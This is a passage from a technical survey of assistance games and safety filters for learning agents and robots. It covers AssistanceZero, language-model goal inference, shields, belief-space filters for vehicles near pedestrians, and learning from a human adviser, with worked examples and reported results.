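Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the human wanted and how to help from a very noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero learns to predict the house the human wants separately from learning how to help. It stopped helping when it had no memory, as expected if it relies on evidence from earlier actions. Once trained, it surprisingly did equally well without the search, so the search seems to help mainly by providing good examples during training.

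### From simulated humans to real ones

AssistanceZero learns the best response to one fixed human model, which avoids the enormous search over pairs of policies. It therefore solves only for the agent's policy, and its usefulness depends on how closely the model resembles real people.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. Those trained only to earn reward, including one that was approximately noisily rational, predicted people's actions poorly and built far too fast. The noisily rational model finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%. A model trained to imitate 18 recorded sessions from five people predicted their actions much better but finished only 17%. They chose a combination that uses search to earn reward while staying close to the imitated behaviour, and it finished 44%.

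With this human model, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house. Another agent, trained first to predict human actions and then to imitate an expert helper, built 2.9%. This baseline was weak because the recordings included only nine sessions with the expert. The result suggests that planning with a simulated human makes good use of scarce data, but it does not suggest that imitation would fail if data were plentiful.

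Sixteen people then built houses alone, with each of the two agents, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation agent and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and someone broke a block or two, it would remove similar ones.

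This is strong evidence that a huge number of possible goals does not by itself make assistance infeasible. But the task has helpful features that the hardest cases lack. Each block the human places reveals part of the plan, houses tend to resemble each other, the agent can dig foundations before it knows what the roof should look like, and most mistakes are easy to reverse. Nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do, or how close AssistanceZero comes to it. Good average performance also doesn't guarantee that AssistanceZero will help with an unusual house.

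### Household tasks and goals in ordinary language

Two later systems use language models to propose goals, so the designer doesn't have to define every possible goal. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to infer several possible goals, with probabilities, from someone's actions. The model was rewarded for goals that made the observed actions likely, so training didn't require the true goals. The proposed goals also had to be plausible, because otherwise the model could score well by proposing that the person wanted every object in the house.

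Twelve people using this system in a simulated home finished their tasks 19.7% faster than they did alone. The same model without the extra training made them only 2.6% faster. In tests with simulated humans, the gain fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when the system considered only one possible goal instead of several. The system avoids computationally intensive inference at each step, but it doesn't account for people who act to inform the agent.

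*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing solvers for assistance games can't handle conversations and goals in ordinary language. Its agent, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose possible goals and simulate how the human would answer a question. REVOIR asks only if the expected improvement in its next action is worth more than the human's time, whereas the average-value rule would never ask.

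In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the human's hidden preferences, such as a wish for non-dairy milk. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the human could easily correct a mistake afterwards. Language models played the humans in these tests, and REVOIR has not yet been tested with real people.

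REVOIR remains tractable by looking only one step ahead, which can make it undervalue information. In the cart task, an agent that has seen one "right" press succeeds with probability 0.8 if it commits immediately. If it waits for one more press and then commits, its chance is

0.68 × 16/17 + 0.32 × ½ = 0.8

so a one-step calculation gives the second press no value at all. Yet continuing to wait for a lead of two would raise the chance to 0.94.

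## Safety filters that take no account of the goal

An agent can be badly wrong about the human's goal without any sign of it. For example, the cart agent that overestimated how reliable people are put the risk of heading for the wrong end at 1.5% when it was 23%. A safety filter that relied on this agent's belief about the goal would repeat the mistake. If the filter does not use the goal at all, its guarantee holds even when the agent has misread the human or has the wrong list of goals.

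Suppose a road crosses the cart's track at cell 5, and the cart must never enter that cell while a vehicle is passing. A collision is equally bad whichever end of the track the human wants to reach, so the filter doesn't need to know the goal. It needs to know where the cart and the vehicles are and how they can move. It therefore still relies on a model, of the surroundings instead of the human. If vehicles can arrive faster than that model allows, the filter can no longer guarantee that the cart will avoid a collision.

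### Working out which actions are safe

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build such a filter for a learning agent. Before learning starts, the designer computes the filter, called a shield, from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment.

One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and people draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The computation treats this as a game against an environment that makes the worst moves the model allows:

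1. Mark every situation that already breaks the rule.
2. Mark every situation in which each available action could lead to a marked one.
3. Repeat the previous step until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked situation, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked one.

When the tank holds 94 litres, opening the valve would let in up to 6 litres before it could close again, enough to fill the tank if nobody drew any water. The shield therefore keeps a closed valve shut above 93 litres, even though any overflow would be three seconds away and might never happen. The calculation does not depend on how much hot water anyone wants, which the learning agent handles separately.

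Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the agent can't break the rule as long as the environment fits the model, and that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, no later choice could remove the resulting risk of breaking the rule. The model has to include everything that could happen, but it doesn't need to include how likely each event is.

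### Removing unsafe actions or replacing them

A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or replace the chosen action if it is unsafe. Replacement works even with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

If the shield replaces actions during training, the designer has to decide whether to give the agent a penalty for the action it originally chose or the reward that the replacement earned. If the agent gets the reward, it may keep choosing unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, add that replacing actions can bias what the agent learns, while removing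 unsafe actions from its options works only with learning algorithms that accept a restricted list of actions.

Either arrangement works with an augmented state. In the cart task, the agent could observe its cell, the lead in presses and the traffic, while the shield checks only the cell and the traffic. If the shield has its own memory, such as how long ago a valve moved, the agent generally needs to observe that too. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the environment and the shield together then form an ordinary Markov decision process, so a learning method that normally finds the best policy will find the best one that uses only allowed actions. For replacement, the proof also requires that the shield's method of picking substitutes doesn't change over time.

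This argument holds only if the state is Markov, so it would not cover a cart agent that sees only its cell and the latest press. The shield would still prevent collisions, but the agent might never learn the best way to help.

In tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine game and the water tank, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shields for the grids, the car and the tank took about two seconds or less to compute. These problems were small, though, and Pranger and Könighofer note that their own software still handles only small sets of states. They keep the model small by including only what matters for safety, so a designer can leave out the goal, the belief and the history of presses.

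### A worked illustration: how a filter can spoil the evidence

A filter that ignores the goal can still make the goal harder to infer. The following calculation illustrates this with the cart, but it is not an experimental result.

The cart is in cell 4, a vehicle is crossing at cell 5, and the two goals are equally likely. The human presses "right", and the filter changes the command to "stay". The press should raise the odds that the goal is cell 7 from 1:1 to 4:1. If the agent stores the filtered command and treats "stay" as uninformative, the odds don't change. When the road clears and the human presses "right" again, the agent gives cell 7 a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.94.

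These errors don't average out, because the filter deletes only presses towards cell 7. Suppose the road stays closed for ten presses and the cart obeys every press the filter doesn't delete. A human who wants cell 7 would build up a lead of 6 on average. But the stored lead matches the cart's position relative to cell 4, and the cart can't move right of cell 4, so the stored lead never rises above zero.

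The simplest remedy is to store the human's press before filtering it, and to infer the goal from that record. The agent also needs a record of the action it carried out, which it should use to learn which actions earn reward, as the agent in Reddy and colleagues' landing game did.

If only the filtered command is available, the agent can sometimes infer the original button press from it. At the crossing, "stay" can only have come from "right", so an agent with access to the filter's rule can recover the full factor of 4. If the filter would change either button to "stay", the agent cannot recover the original press.

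Removing options from the human causes a different problem. If the control panel disables "right" while the road is closed, the human can press only "left" whichever end is the goal, so the press carries no information about the goal. An agent that still used the usual probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would treat the press as evidence favoring cell 1 by 4 to 1.

When several actions remain, the agent has to rescale their probabilities so that they sum to 1:

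P(action | goal, allowed actions) = P(action | goal) / Σ P(allowed action | goal)

This is exact for a noisily rational human, because removing an option doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. Suppose the panel also has a "stay" button, and the human presses the button towards the goal with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

| Press | Evidence with all three buttons | Evidence with "right" disabled |
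|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 to 1 for cell 7 | – |
| Stay | None | 4.5 to 1 for cell 7 |
| Left | 8 to 1 for cell 1 | 1.8 to 1 for cell 1 |

With "right" disabled, "stay" becomes good evidence that the goal is cell 7, since someone who wanted cell 1 would probably have pressed "left". The model of the human may also need refitting once the filter is running, because people may press more carelessly if they expect the filter to catch their mistakes.

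### When the agent can't see every danger

The shields described so far can observe everything that matters for safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that can't observe all of it, such as one that has to avoid a moving robot it can see only at close range.

Carr and colleagues' shield keeps a list of all the states the world could be in, without assigning them probabilities. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, there will still be a plan that is certain to avoid danger and eventually reach a target. They rely on an earlier proof that probabilities don't affect whether such a plan exists. The designer therefore has to specify which changes of state are possible, but not how likely they are.

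They tested the shield in six grid tasks with runs of 5,000 episodes. The table shows the average number of episodes in which the agent broke the safety rule.

| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

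The results with the shield on confirm the proof. More surprisingly, the agent also did well when the shield was phased out, which gave it a chance to learn from occasional mistakes. Five violations would still be far too many if each could injure somebody.

Carr and colleagues also gave the agent the list of possible states as an extra observation, which is another form of augmented state. In a maze with hidden traps, a shielded agent learned quickly with the list but needed about 2,000 episodes without it. The list alone did not keep agents safe, because it describes where the agent might be but not which actions lead to danger.

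### Allowing a small risk

A shield that permits no risk can block almost all of an agent's actions. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a slippery corridor with a pit. The agent had a 12.5% chance of falling in, which was within the test's 20% limit, but a classical shield still blocked 98% of its actions.

A limit such as 20% is harder to enforce than it looks. Earlier probabilistic shields judged each action separately, so an agent could take many small risks that added up to a large one. Heck and colleagues also prove that, in general, no shield can enforce such a limit without sometimes blocking an agent that respects it.

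Suppose a coin toss sends the cart down one of two tracks, each with a move that always causes a crash, and the limit is a 50% chance of crashing. An agent that would crash on only one of the tracks is within the limit, but one that would crash on both is not. The shield observes only the track that came up, so it can't distinguish these agents. If it allows both moves, the agent that would crash on both tracks still has a 100% chance of crashing. If it blocks either move, it interferes with an agent that would crash only on that track and was therefore within the limit.

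An ideal safe shield allows so much that any addition would break the limit. Heck and colleagues work towards such shields by starting with only the safest actions and adding choices that agents have made, as long as the worst permitted behaviour stays within the limit. The table shows results for a drone delivery task with a limit of 20% and an agent trained without regard to safety.

| Shield | Chance of reaching a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
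|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Variant of an earlier probabilistic shield | 24.0% | About 100% |
| New shield, built from recorded behaviour | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| New shield, built during use | 16.0% | 53.8% |

Heck and colleagues point out that the order of the additions matters, because less useful choices added early can prevent better ones later. This could be a problem for an agent that helps with a different goal each time, since risks that suited the first few goals might use up the allowance that later goals need. Even a shield with no information about goals could therefore favour some of them.

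The new shields also require accurate probabilities. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues estimate these while the agent explores (*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Blocking the action is safer at first, but it can stop the agent from collecting the data that would show whether the risk exceeds the limit.

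### Correcting a driver as little as possible

When a person is steering, the filter has to correct the person's commands as well as the agent's. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) presents a filter for a racing simulator that corrects the driver's commands without any model of what the driver intends.

At each moment, the safety margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. Let V(x) be the smallest margin the car would reach from state x if it were driven as safely as possible from then on. Let Q(x, u) be the same quantity if the car first carries out command u. The filter chooses the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

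Q(x, u) ≥ c × V(x)

where the designer sets c between 0 and 1. Oh and colleagues used 0.7, so if V is 10, a command has to keep Q at 7 or more. The amount a driver can give up in one step shrinks as the danger gets closer, which makes the filter step in early and gently. A conventional "last-resort" filter does nothing until V reaches zero and then takes over completely.

Reddy and colleagues' landing agent chose actions by almost the same rule, but its Q-values measured success at the task, which depends on the goal, while the Q-values here measure only safety.

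Oh and colleagues divided 83 people into three groups with similar driving experience: 29 used the new filter, 29 used the last-resort filter and 25 had no help. Everyone drove for five minutes alone, ten minutes with whatever help their group received, and another five minutes alone. Before the middle session, participants heard only that they might receive help.

People using the new filter left the track significantly less often than those without help, and had almost no failures of any kind. The last-resort filter did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. The new filter intervened more often (30.3% of the time versus 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's commands was much smaller (0.184 versus 0.305).

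Drivers with the new filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort one, and were more satisfied than either of the other groups. The group without help felt most in control, though not significantly more so than the new filter's group. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter doesn't compromise the driver's sense of control, but a study with groups of 25 to 29 people could easily miss a modest loss. Both assisted groups became slower in the final session, when they drove alone again. This might be a sign of over-reliance, but the difference was not significant.

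The study is good evidence that a filter can respect what people are trying to do without inferring it, because their commands contain much of the relevant information. It didn't include a filter that inferred intentions, so it doesn't show whether inference would have helped further. The filter's safety was also tested in experiments but not guaranteed, because a neural network learned the values of Q. When the researchers let the filter search all possible commands, errors in the network made the filter less safe, so they restricted the search to mixtures of the driver's command and the safest one.

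### Overcaution, and rules that depend on the goal

A filter that ignores what people want must still assume something about what they might do. The safest assumption is that they might do anything physically possible. Suppose a kitchen robot needs one second to stop, and a person nearby could step 1.5 metres in any direction in that time. The robot would have to stay at least 1.5 metres away, so it could never pass anyone in a narrow kitchen, even someone standing still to let it by.

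Oh and colleagues trained their safety filter with opponents that drove normally, because an opponent that wanted to cause a crash could always swerve into a car beside it, and a filter that guarded against this would make overtaking impossible. They give this choice of opponents as one possible reason why the filter didn't significantly reduce collisions. The filter has no model of the driver's intentions, but its safety still depends on how other drivers behave.

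Worst-case assumptions hinder an agent less when it has plenty of room. Pranger and Könighofer tested a shield that assumed a patrolling opponent was trying to catch the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its destination without being caught, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught.

A more basic difficulty is that some safety rules depend on what the human wants. In the submarine game, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, which is sensible whatever the player is trying to do. It also stopped the submarine from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board, which makes sense only if the player wants to rescue divers. Carr and colleagues' shield depends on the task too, because the designer has to list the target states the agent must be able to reach.

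If the goal is hidden and the safety rule is never to enter the wrong end, Carr and colleagues' shield would permanently keep the cart out of both ends. Every press is possible under both goals, so no sequence of presses removes either goal from the shield's list. After 20 "right" presses in a row, the odds favour cell 7 by more than a trillion to one, but the shield would still block the move into it.

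Allowing a small risk doesn't solve this problem if the filter ignores the presses. Without them, each end has a 50% chance of being the wrong one, so the filter has to block both ends at any risk limit below 50% and allow both at any higher limit. To allow the cart into cell 7 only when the evidence is strong enough, the filter has to use the agent's belief, and its guarantee then depends on the human model being right.

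## Safety filters that use the inferred goal

A worst-case filter would stop the kitchen robot from passing someone who is standing aside for it. But someone who has stood still for several seconds is probably waiting for the robot to pass, and a filter that used this evidence could allow the robot to continue.

Researchers have mostly studied such filters on simulated cars. The agent drives, and the human is a pedestrian or another driver whose hidden goal is their destination. The agent infers this goal to predict how the human will move, not to help them get there. The prediction lets it avoid a collision without waiting longer than it has to.

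### Planning around a fixed filter

An agent can benefit from its belief about the human's goal even if its safety filter doesn't use that belief. In *SHARP*, Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) kept a shield that guards against everything the other driver could do and gave the belief only to the planner, which uses it to predict when the shield will override it.

Suppose overtaking saves four seconds if the driver ahead keeps to the lane. If the driver drifts across, the shield brakes hard and the agent loses 20 seconds. Overtaking saves time on average only if the probability of drifting is below 4/24, or one in six. A planner that ignores the shield leaves out the 20-second loss, so it overtakes too often. If the agent's belief is wrong, the agent loses time, but the shield still prevents the collision.

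SHARP's planner builds a tree of possible human actions, updates the belief along each branch and marks the points where the shield would take over. Hu and colleagues tested it on a simulated motorway and at a junction, using 50 recorded human trajectories in each. On average, it performed at least 16% better than a planner that had the same shield and belief but did not anticipate the shield. Recorded drivers can't react to the agent, so the researchers also ran 50 trials with a simulated driver who could, and SHARP again performed better. *Active uncertainty reduction for safe and efficient interaction planning* extends the approach to agents that also act to learn about people's goals and attention.

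*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not infer goals. Its planner uses the worst-case safety values to steer away from danger before the shield has to act. It completed all 100 simulated U-turns without a collision, although some other drivers accelerated to cut it off. A similar planner without the safety values collided in 10% of trials.

So a worst-case filter doesn't always stop an agent from acting. But the worst case here was fairly mild, because the filter assumed other drivers could turn at most 10 degrees per second, a sixth of the agent's own limit. The system also took 0.78 seconds to compute each planning step, while the steps were only 0.1 seconds apart.

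### Adding the belief to the filter's state

How much a filter can safely allow depends on how quickly the agent can learn. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, modelled the agent's estimate as a state that changes with each observation. This let them calculate the shortest and longest time the agent might need to learn someone's goal. In the cart task, the agent can reach 98% certainty in as few as three presses, if they all match. There is no upper limit, because presses can keep cancelling each other out.

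*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter based on this idea, now called a belief-space safety filter. In the paper's main example, a vehicle approaches someone crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and may be heading for any of nine places. The filter uses the combined state z = (x, b), where x describes the positions and movement of the vehicle and the person, and b is the belief. The combined state has 18 numbers: five for the vehicle, two for the person's position, two for the types and nine for the destinations.

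At each moment, the filter does four things:

1. It updates the belief from the person's latest movement, using Bayes' rule.
2. It sets aside every hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold ε, which was 0.2 for the two types.
3. It collects all the actions that the remaining hypotheses allow. This is the inferred set, Û(z).
4. It checks whether the vehicle can stay safe whatever the person does within that set.

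In the example, a pedestrian can cross the road in either direction at up to 2 metres per second, while a Segway rider can move at up to 8 metres per second, but only in one direction. Suppose the vehicle needs two seconds to pass in front of someone 10 metres from its path. In that time a pedestrian could cover only 4 metres but a Segway rider could cover 16, so the vehicle has to wait until it can set aside the hypothesis that the person is riding a Segway.

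If the person stands still, and a pedestrian is three times as likely as a Segway rider to do so for each half-second, the probability of a Segway rider falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after half a second and to 0.1 after one second. The vehicle can then go. The Segway rider's actions return to the inferred set as soon as that probability climbs back to 0.2.

The safety value of a combined state satisfies

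V(z) = min { g(x), maxᵤ minₕ V(F(z, u, h)) }, with h in Û(z)

Here g(x) is the current safety margin, negative after a collision or once the vehicle has left the road. The agent chooses u, the human chooses h, and F gives the next combined state. V(z) is the smallest margin the vehicle would ever reach if it drove as safely as possible while the person took the most dangerous actions in the inferred set. The filter intervenes when the agent's proposed action would take V below a chosen level.

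A worst-case filter uses the same equation with x in place of z and a fixed set of human actions. The difference matters most for the future, because F includes the belief update and the calculation therefore accounts for what the agent would learn during the period being checked. Earlier filters that used a belief assumed it would stay the same throughout that period.

### The vehicle and the pedestrian

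Hu and colleagues first tested a version with only five numbers in the combined state, which was small enough to solve accurately. Neither the worst-case policy nor the belief-space policy failed in 1,000 trials, but the belief-space policy got past the person faster, in an average of 4.73 seconds compared with 6.27. A policy that assumed the most likely type was correct was slightly faster still, at 4.49 seconds, but it failed in 11% of trials.

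Exact methods become impractical beyond about seven variables, so *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* uses neural networks for the full version. One network drove the vehicle, and another controlled the person and was trained to cause a failure. In 1,000 trials against this adversary, the belief-space filter kept the vehicle safe in 94.3% of trials and completed 99.8%. A filter that used only the physical state kept it safe in 77.7% and completed 37.6%.

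Those completion rates seem to count every trial that ended within ten seconds, even if the vehicle crashed. Counting only safe finishes, as the 2023 paper does, gives 94.1% and 15.4%. An exact worst-case filter never failed in the small version, so the 22.3% failure rate probably reflects the difficulty of training a network to guard against so many actions, rather than a danger inherent in guarding against more of them.

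The adversary learned to exploit the belief by alternating between pedestrian and Segway movements, which kept it close to 50:50. As long as both types stayed above the threshold, the simulation let the adversary use the movements of either, and the vehicle had to guard against both. In one trial, the vehicle responded by steering left, which drew the person into moving in a direction that only a pedestrian could. The vehicle then turned right and passed safely in front.

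Nobody can alternate between walking and riding like this, so the simulated person was in one way a harder opponent than a real one. Deception is also a problem only when inferring things about other agents. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers physical properties, such as mass and friction, and so does not face this problem.

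*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) defines a deceptive policy as one that knowingly gives another agent a false belief. The simulated pedestrian mostly kept the vehicle from forming a confident belief, which delays the vehicle. A false belief would be more dangerous, since someone could behave like a pedestrian until the vehicle set aside the Segway hypothesis, and then accelerate. In the trials above, the simulation prevented this by replacing any action outside the inferred set with one inside it.

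### The condition behind the guarantee

Hu and colleagues proved that from any combined state where V is at least zero, the agent can stay safe for as long as the inference condition holds, meaning that the human's actual action lies in the inferred set at every step. The condition doesn't require the agent to identify the right hypothesis. For example, a Segway rider moving at 2 metres per second doesn't violate it, even if the vehicle has ruled out Segways, because a pedestrian could move at that speed too.

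The condition fails if the belief lags behind the person's behaviour, if the designer has underestimated what a type can do, or if the threshold is too high. The threshold does not limit risk. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.19 is still quite likely to be true, but the filter ignores it on the assumption that the belief will catch up before the person does anything that only this hypothesis allows. As the threshold approaches zero, the filter keeps every hypothesis and becomes a worst-case filter again.

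A designer could apply the same threshold to the cart's rule against entering the wrong end. With ε = 0.02, the filter would allow the move into cell 7 after three "right" presses and no "left" ones. It would then treat the risk of a mistake as zero, although the risk is 1.5% if the human is 80% reliable and 23% if the human is only 60% reliable.

Hu and colleagues let the simulated person act outside the inferred set to see what happens when the condition fails. In the small version, the belief-space policy's failure rate rose from 0 to 3.3%, while the worst-case policy still never failed. The table shows results for the full version, with 1,000 trials per row. "Unfinished" includes failures and trials that ran out of time.

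| Simulated person | Worst-case: failed | Worst-case: unfinished | Belief-space: failed | Belief-space: unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary kept within the inferred set | 22.3% | 84.6% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Same adversary, free to leave the set | 8.1% | 84.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Adversary trained without the belief | 7.4% | 81.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Noisily rational, walking to a destination | 5.2% | 54.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

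The second row is the strongest evidence against letting a filter use the belief. When the adversary could act unexpectedly, the belief-space policy failed more than four times as often as the worst-case policy. It still got past the person safely in far more trials, but it failed in over a third of its encounters, which is too often for a vehicle to be useful. The last row is the strongest evidence in favour. When the person simply walked to a destination, the belief-space policy almost always finished and hardly ever failed.

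Breaking the condition doesn't always cause a failure. In one demonstration, the vehicle initially assigned a probability of 0.92 to the person not crossing the road and 0.01 to each of the other eight destinations, which were all below the threshold. The person crossed, and later turned back abruptly towards a destination that the vehicle had excluded. The belief-space policy recovered in time, and the vehicle got past.

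A policy that relied on the most likely hypothesis collided, as did one that permanently discarded unlikely hypotheses. The worst-case policy stopped and never got through. This was a single run, and the table gives a better idea of how often such recoveries fail.

### Testing where the inference can be trusted

The proof also assumes that the safety value is exact, which a neural network's estimate is not. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* therefore replaces the proof with a statistical test based on conformal prediction, a way of turning a sample of past results into a guarantee about new ones. The designer draws N random starting states from the region that the network considers safe, simulates each for ten seconds with the filter running, and counts the failures, k. The certified failure rate is the smallest p for which

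Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is p. With β set to 1 in 100,000, a designer who saw no failures in 1,000 runs could certify only that the failure rate is at most about 1.1%, so the test needs many runs.

In 20,000 runs, the vehicle failed 438 times. The inference condition did not hold in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) ended in failure. When the condition held, the vehicle failed in about 0.5% of runs. Most failures therefore came from the few runs in which the agent misread the person.

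The paper excludes starting states where inference is likely to fail. A classifier trained on a million simulated starts predicts whether the inference condition will hold for the whole run, and the filter operates only if the classifier predicts that it will. The classifier rejected 4.67% of starts. Making the filter stricter everywhere, by raising the safety level it requires from 0.1 to 0.7, increased certified safety from 97.34% to 98.7% but also prevented the filter from operating in many situations it could have handled.

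| | All starts in the learned safe region | Only starts where inference is trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 runs | 438 | 107 |
| Failures with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |
| Certified safety | 97.34% | 99.21% |

Incorrect inference still caused nearly all the remaining failures. Oddly, failures with correct inference also fell, from 100 to 6. The classifier probably learned to reject some starts that were dangerous for other reasons, such as a person already being very close.

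The filter is the same in both columns. The improvement comes from declining the hardest cases, and the 99.21% excludes those cases. The paper suggests switching to a more conservative filter or, in assisted driving, handing control back to the driver. The driver would then take over in the situations that are hardest for the system. By default, the check happens only once, at the start of the encounter, though a designer could repeat it.

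A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers the vehicle's failure rate only against one fixed opponent policy in simulation, from starting states drawn in the same way. The paper argues that the test is still useful because the simulated pedestrian was trained to cause failures, so a less aggressive person should cause no more failures. This is plausible for ordinary pedestrians, but the trained network may not have found the most effective attack. The 36.4% failure rate in the earlier trials shows how much the result can depend on the opponent, although those trials did not start only from states in the learned safe region.

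Real people may also change their behaviour in response to the filter. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the circular problem this creates. Suppose a designer records pedestrians around a slow, cautious car and finds that they stay close to their predicted paths. The car can then safely leave less room and drive faster. But pedestrians behave differently around a faster car, so the recordings no longer represent their behaviour.

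Their remedy is to change the car's policy in small steps and add a margin for how people might react. For example, the car might start by allowing for pedestrians straying up to 2 metres from their predicted paths. If recordings show that they nearly always stay within 1.2 metres, and the next policy could change their paths by at most 0.3 metres, the car can reduce its allowance to 1.5 metres. The designer then records pedestrians again under the new policy. The guarantee holds at every step, but only if the designer knows a limit on how strongly people react to a change in the car's behaviour. That limit is itself a human model, though a much less demanding one than a list of goals.

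### What to fall back on

If the agent can tell that its human model has stopped working, it can go back to guarding against every movement the human could make. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) builds this check into the inference. The agent estimates whether another driver is leading or giving way, and how rational the driver appears to be. It guards only against movements that are likely under this estimate. When a driver does something that doesn't fit the model, the estimated rationality drops, all movements become about equally likely, and the agent again guards against all of them.

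The same mechanism gives some protection when the true goal is missing from the robot's list. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), a person walked to two goals on the list and then back to the starting point, which was not on it. The return trip made the person look irrational, so the robot became less sure of its predictions. It kept about the same minimum distance from the person as robots with fixed high or low confidence, and finished several seconds sooner. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) uses a similar measure of confidence to set the size of the area the robot avoids.

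A designer can also make the filter less dependent on a single belief. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes a shield for agents with unreliable sensors that considers a range of beliefs consistent with limited data. In the cart example, the filter could assume that the human's reliability is between 60% and 80%. It would then need a lead of eight presses to keep the risk of entering the wrong end below 5% across that range, compared with three if the reliability were known to be 80%. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) allows for errors in a learned filter's predictions by adjusting the point at which the filter takes over as the system runs.

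These fallbacks don't help if they start too late. In the earlier example, the vehicle set aside the Segway hypothesis and set off in front of someone 10 metres away. If that person does have a Segway and accelerates to 8 metres per second, they reach the vehicle's path in 1.25 seconds, before the vehicle has cleared it. Switching to a worst-case filter at that point achieves little, because the vehicle is already in a position that such a filter would never have allowed. The belief-space calculation allows for hypotheses that regain probability gradually, but not for a sudden action that every remaining hypothesis rules out.

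If a designer required the fallback to always work, the vehicle could never enter such a position, and the filter would be the worst-case filter again. A filter that uses the belief therefore always gives up the worst-case guarantee in some situations. For dangers that are the same whatever the human wants, this is worthwhile only where the worst-case filter would leave the agent stuck or has no safe action left to allow.

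Hu and colleagues found examples of the second kind at a simulated junction, where the worst-case policy swerved off the road to avoid an oncoming car but the belief-space policy got through. When the other car instead followed a path recorded from real traffic, both policies got through safely, as did a simpler planner that had failed every adversarial test. The belief may therefore matter less for safety in everyday traffic than the adversarial tests suggest.

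An agent helping someone is in a better position than a car among strangers, because the person wants to be understood and has no reason to deceive it. The agent is more likely to have a wrong model of the person than to be deceived, as with the cart user who is 60% reliable. When the safety rule depends on the goal, the agent has no useful worst-case filter to fall back on. The sensible fallback for the cart is then to stay in the middle of the track, where stopping is safe under either goal, and collect more presses or ask the user.

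## Learning both the goal and the dangers from a human adviser

A shield needs a designer who can describe the dangers in advance. Without that description, an agent may still be able to learn both the dangers and the goal from a person who knows them. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes an agent that can hand any decision to such a person, called the adviser.

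At each step, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the adviser and sees what the adviser does. An action has the same effect whoever chooses it. The adviser knows how the environment works and what earns reward. The agent knows neither and never sees the reward, so it can learn the goal only from the adviser's choices. This setup is a special case of an assistance game, but the adviser doesn't have to teach.

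### Why an agent can't learn safely alone

Kosoy measures success by a weighted average of the rewards, which lies between 0 and 1:

U = Σ e^(−n/t) rₙ / Σ e^(−n/t)

Here rₙ is the reward at step n, and t is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. Regret is the best policy's expected U minus the agent's expected U. A wasted step reduces U by only about 1/t. A trap is a state that reduces U by a fixed share however large t is, because nothing the agent does afterwards can make up for it.

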